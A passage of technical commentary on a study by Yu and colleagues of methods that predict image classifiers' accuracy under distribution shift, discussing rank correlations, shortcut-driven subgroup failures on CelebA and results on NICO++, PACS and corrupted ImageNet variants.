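Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The table only partly supports this, since nine methods worked on the changed backgrounds of NICO++ and only two on the corruptions of TinyImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because changing the backgrounds alters the images but not how the images relate to the labels. Methods that use no labels can't detect concept shift, and neither can embedding distances.

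A high rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the drop. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1. Ranking models by ID accuracy is a natural baseline for choosing between them, but it is not among the ten methods. On iWildCam, where none of the ten was effective, Miller and colleagues had found that ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well, though with a different set of models.

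The worst failures were on subgroups where a shortcut learned in training gives the wrong answer. In the CelebA training photographs, most blond people are women, and the test subgroup consists of blond men. Models tend to misclassify these men with high confidence, so methods that rely on confidence can overestimate accuracy. One method had a rank correlation of −0.92 on this subgroup, so a developer who followed it would have tended to pick the worst models. The subgroup has only 180 images, but sampling noise would push a correlation towards zero rather than −1.

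The methods ranked models much more accurately on subgroups without such a shortcut. When Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on each object class of PACS separately, the average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. On ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, the method based on slightly changed images ranked models less accurately as the corruption became more severe.
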